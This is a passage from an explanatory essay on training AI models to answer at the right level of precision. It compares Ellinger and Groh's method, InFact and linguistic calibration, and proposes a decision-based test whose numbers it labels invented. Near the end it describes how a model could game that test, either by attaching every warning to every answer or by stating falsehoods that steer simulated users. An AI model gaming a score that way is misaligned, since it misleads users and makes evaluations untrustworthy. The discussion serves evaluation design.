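| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Training doubled Ministral's score for dates compared with the fixed rule, despite the lower accuracy. Unlike the fixed rule, the trained model could give a full date when its evidence was good and decline to answer when it didn't know the year. Qwen's lead over the rule on dates is small enough to be due to chance, and LFM's is practically zero. DRAG beat training on places for Ministral and Qwen, but it needs 20 sampled replies for every question.

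Gemma did worse than the fixed rule on dates because its replies often agree on a false answer. All 20 of its samples gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898, five years too late. All 20 also gave Nairobi as the place where Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died, but he died in Mombasa. Training then taught Gemma to repeat both mistakes.

Requiring more replies to match might have helped. On a separate set of questions, the dates that Gemma's replies agreed on scored 0.26 when 16 of 20 replies had to match and 0.36 when all 20 did, though part of that rise comes from leaving out more questions. For places, the same change lowered LFM's score from 0.30 to 0.17, so one threshold won't suit every model.

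Gemma may not have needed the training for places. Telling it to answer only at a level of detail it was confident of raised its score from 0.19 to 0.33. The same instruction barely changed the scores of LFM and Qwen and lowered Ministral's. A developer with a strong model should therefore try prompting before training, though a result from one open model is weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

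### Questions without a fixed ladder

Dates and places are the easy cases because people agree on their levels of precision, such as year and month. Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on four kinds of question they had left out of training, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. The share of correct answers rose by 11 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model.

Some of the new answers were useful. When asked who wrote the *Henriade*, LFM answered Jean Racine before training and "a French author" afterward, which is true of the real author, Voltaire. But over a third of Qwen's correct answers contained no more information than a stock phrase like "an author". Vague edited replies have the same problem, and a test that only counts correct answers wouldn't detect it.

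Before training, Gemma declined about half of these questions. Afterwards it answered nearly all of them, and the share it got wrong rose from 24% to 61%. One likely reason is that only about 2% of its main training examples had "I don't know" as the answer, compared with 22% for LFM. Gemma's replies about famous people agreed with each other so often that few of its examples showed it declining, and it learned to answer even when asked about less familiar people and books.

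All four models learned to make their answers coarser more often when the original model had been unsure. The effect varied greatly, with the odds of a coarser answer 11 times as high for Qwen on the left-out questions but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on SimpleQA.

### Teaching models to say more

A model can also be too vague, so *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) trains models to give more information. According to Ellinger and Groh, one stage of the training replaces correct but vague answers with more specific ones from the reference list, and replaces wrong answers with abstentions. A model that answered "a Scottish novelist" would learn to say "Alistair MacLean".

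A training example that adds a name the model left out is useful if the model knew the name and held it back. If it didn't know, the example teaches it a new fact and, worse, to give details beyond its evidence. Ellinger and Groh cite earlier research suggesting that training on new facts may increase made-up answers. A developer could add the finer detail to a training example only when repeated samples show that the model already knows it.

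*InFact* penalises errors in training, but its evaluation gives them a score of 0, the same as abstentions. In the example where the model was 95% sure of the year, it would need to be 73% sure of the day to give it with the penalty, but only 51% sure without it.

### Adding the user's decision

None of these scores depends on what the user needs the answer for. Suppose again that a model is 95% sure of Earhart's birth year. The year alone is of little use to the user who is working out her age at her disappearance, so a correct year might score 0.1 and a correct day still 1. If errors score −1, giving the year scores 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.045 on average, and the model should give the day if it is more than about 52% sure of it. For the teacher with the timeline, a correct decade is worth as much as a correct day and is at least as likely to be right, so giving the day never improves the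 average score.

A model that is 60% sure of the day should therefore give it to the first user, marked as uncertain, and leave it out for the second. A model can't learn this from Ellinger and Groh's training, because the training questions don't include a purpose.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer because it judges a text by its effect on a reader. The method first trains a model to include statements of confidence in its paragraphs, such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A second model, the reader, then uses each paragraph to give probabilities for the answers to a related question. The first model gets a higher reward when the reader puts more probability on the right answer.

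A logarithmic score, for example, penalizes bluffing heavily. If the writer states a wrong date as fact, the reader may give the right date a probability of only 1%, which scores ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6. If the writer makes the doubt clear and the reader gives the right date 30%, the score is ln 0.3 ≈ −1.2. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, which is now very old. The trained model was about as accurate as versions trained for factual accuracy and better calibrated, including on scientific and medical questions it hadn't trained on.

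This reward would make an assistant's doubts easier to interpret, which helps with almost any decision. But it gives every question the same weight. A paragraph that helped the reader predict the exact number of trips would earn the same reward whether the commuter expects 420 trips or 310, although knowing the number is worth about 5 cents to the first commuter and $34 to the second.

### A proposed test

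A test could go further and score what the reader does. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented:

1. Collect questions for which many real outcomes are on record, such as how long 200 people took to walk a trail. Show the assistant some of the records.
2. Ask the same question several times with different decisions attached, and once with no purpose given.
3. Give only the assistant's reply to a simulated user, who knows the options and their costs and picks one.
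4. Work out the average cost of that choice over the records the assistant didn't see, and add a charge for each word the user had to read.
5. Check separately whether the reply was true and had support in the records.

Suppose that walkers typically take about three hours, all take more than two, and one in four takes more than four. One user will pack lunch if the walk takes over two hours. Another wants to catch the last bus, which leaves four hours after the start. That user can reserve a seat on a later shuttle for $10, or risk paying $60 for a taxi. Relying on the bus costs 0.25 × $60 = $15 on average, so the user should reserve the seat. With a reading charge of 1 cent a word, and assuming that a user who hears only "three hours" trusts the bus, the average costs are:

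| Reply | Packing lunch | Catching the bus |
|---|---|---|
| "3 hours 4 minutes" | $0.04 | $15.04 |
| "About three hours" | $0.03 | $15.03 |
| "About three hours, but one walker in four takes over four" | $0.11 | $10.11 |

The best assistant gives the first user the short answer and the second user the long one, and it leaves out the extra minutes in "3 hours 4 minutes" because they help neither user.

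The test should also vary how many records the assistant sees, to distinguish two precision errors. An assistant that says "one walker in four" after seeing only four records claims more than its evidence supports. If it has 150 records and gives the person packing lunch a full breakdown of walking times, the detail is sound but useless. An assistant that responds to the evidence but ignores the purpose would make only the second error.

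Scoring each reply against a single walker would be misleading. Three in four walkers catch the bus, and for them the careless reply looks better than the careful one because it saves the $10 for a seat. Averaging over all the held-back records avoids this.

### Where the proposed test could go wrong

An assistant could score well without adapting its answers to each user. In the example, giving both users the long reply costs only 8 cents more in total than giving each user the best reply, while giving both the short one costs $4.92 more. A model that attached every possible warning to every answer would get a nearly perfect score. The test therefore needs a baseline that gives all users the same reply, whichever works best overall, like Ellinger and Groh's fixed level. It also needs questions with so many possible uses that covering them all would take a page.

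The test's designers invent the stakes, and their choices can decide the result. If the taxi cost $30, relying on the bus would cost $7.50 on average, less than the shuttle seat, and the warning would no longer change the choice. A test with only $60 taxis would reward caution in general. The designers should include prices on both sides of each break-even point and check whether the ranking of models stays the same when they double or halve the costs. The charge for reading is just as arbitrary, though in this example the eight extra words are worth reading at up to about 62 cents each.

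Simulated users may also be easy to exploit. "Most walkers take over four hours" is false, but it would get the second user to reserve the seat. The speakers that Sumers and colleagues simulated exaggerated in much the same way when only the listener's next choice counted. The design therefore checks truth separately. It could also give the simulated user a second decision that the assistant isn't told about, such as what to tell a friend whose bus leaves after five hours. A false claim that helped with the first decision could then harm the second.

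Real people may not behave like the simulated user. Many walkers who hear "about three hours" would leave a margin without being told, and others would ignore "one in four" when they should act on it. Researchers would need to give human readers some of the same choices to see where the simulation differs.

Stating the user's purpose makes the task easier than it is in practice, since most users don't mention one. In a version that leaves the purpose out, the simulated users could have different hidden decisions to make, and the assistant could ask a question in exchange for a penalty. Results from the two versions should be reported separately, because an assistant may be good at using a decision it knows about and bad at guessing one.

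It would be safer to use the design only as a test at first, because a model trained on the score might make thousands of attempts and learn to use whichever phrases the simulated user overreacts to. Developers who do train on the score should test the resulting model with different simulated users, and with people, on decisions that weren't in the training set.
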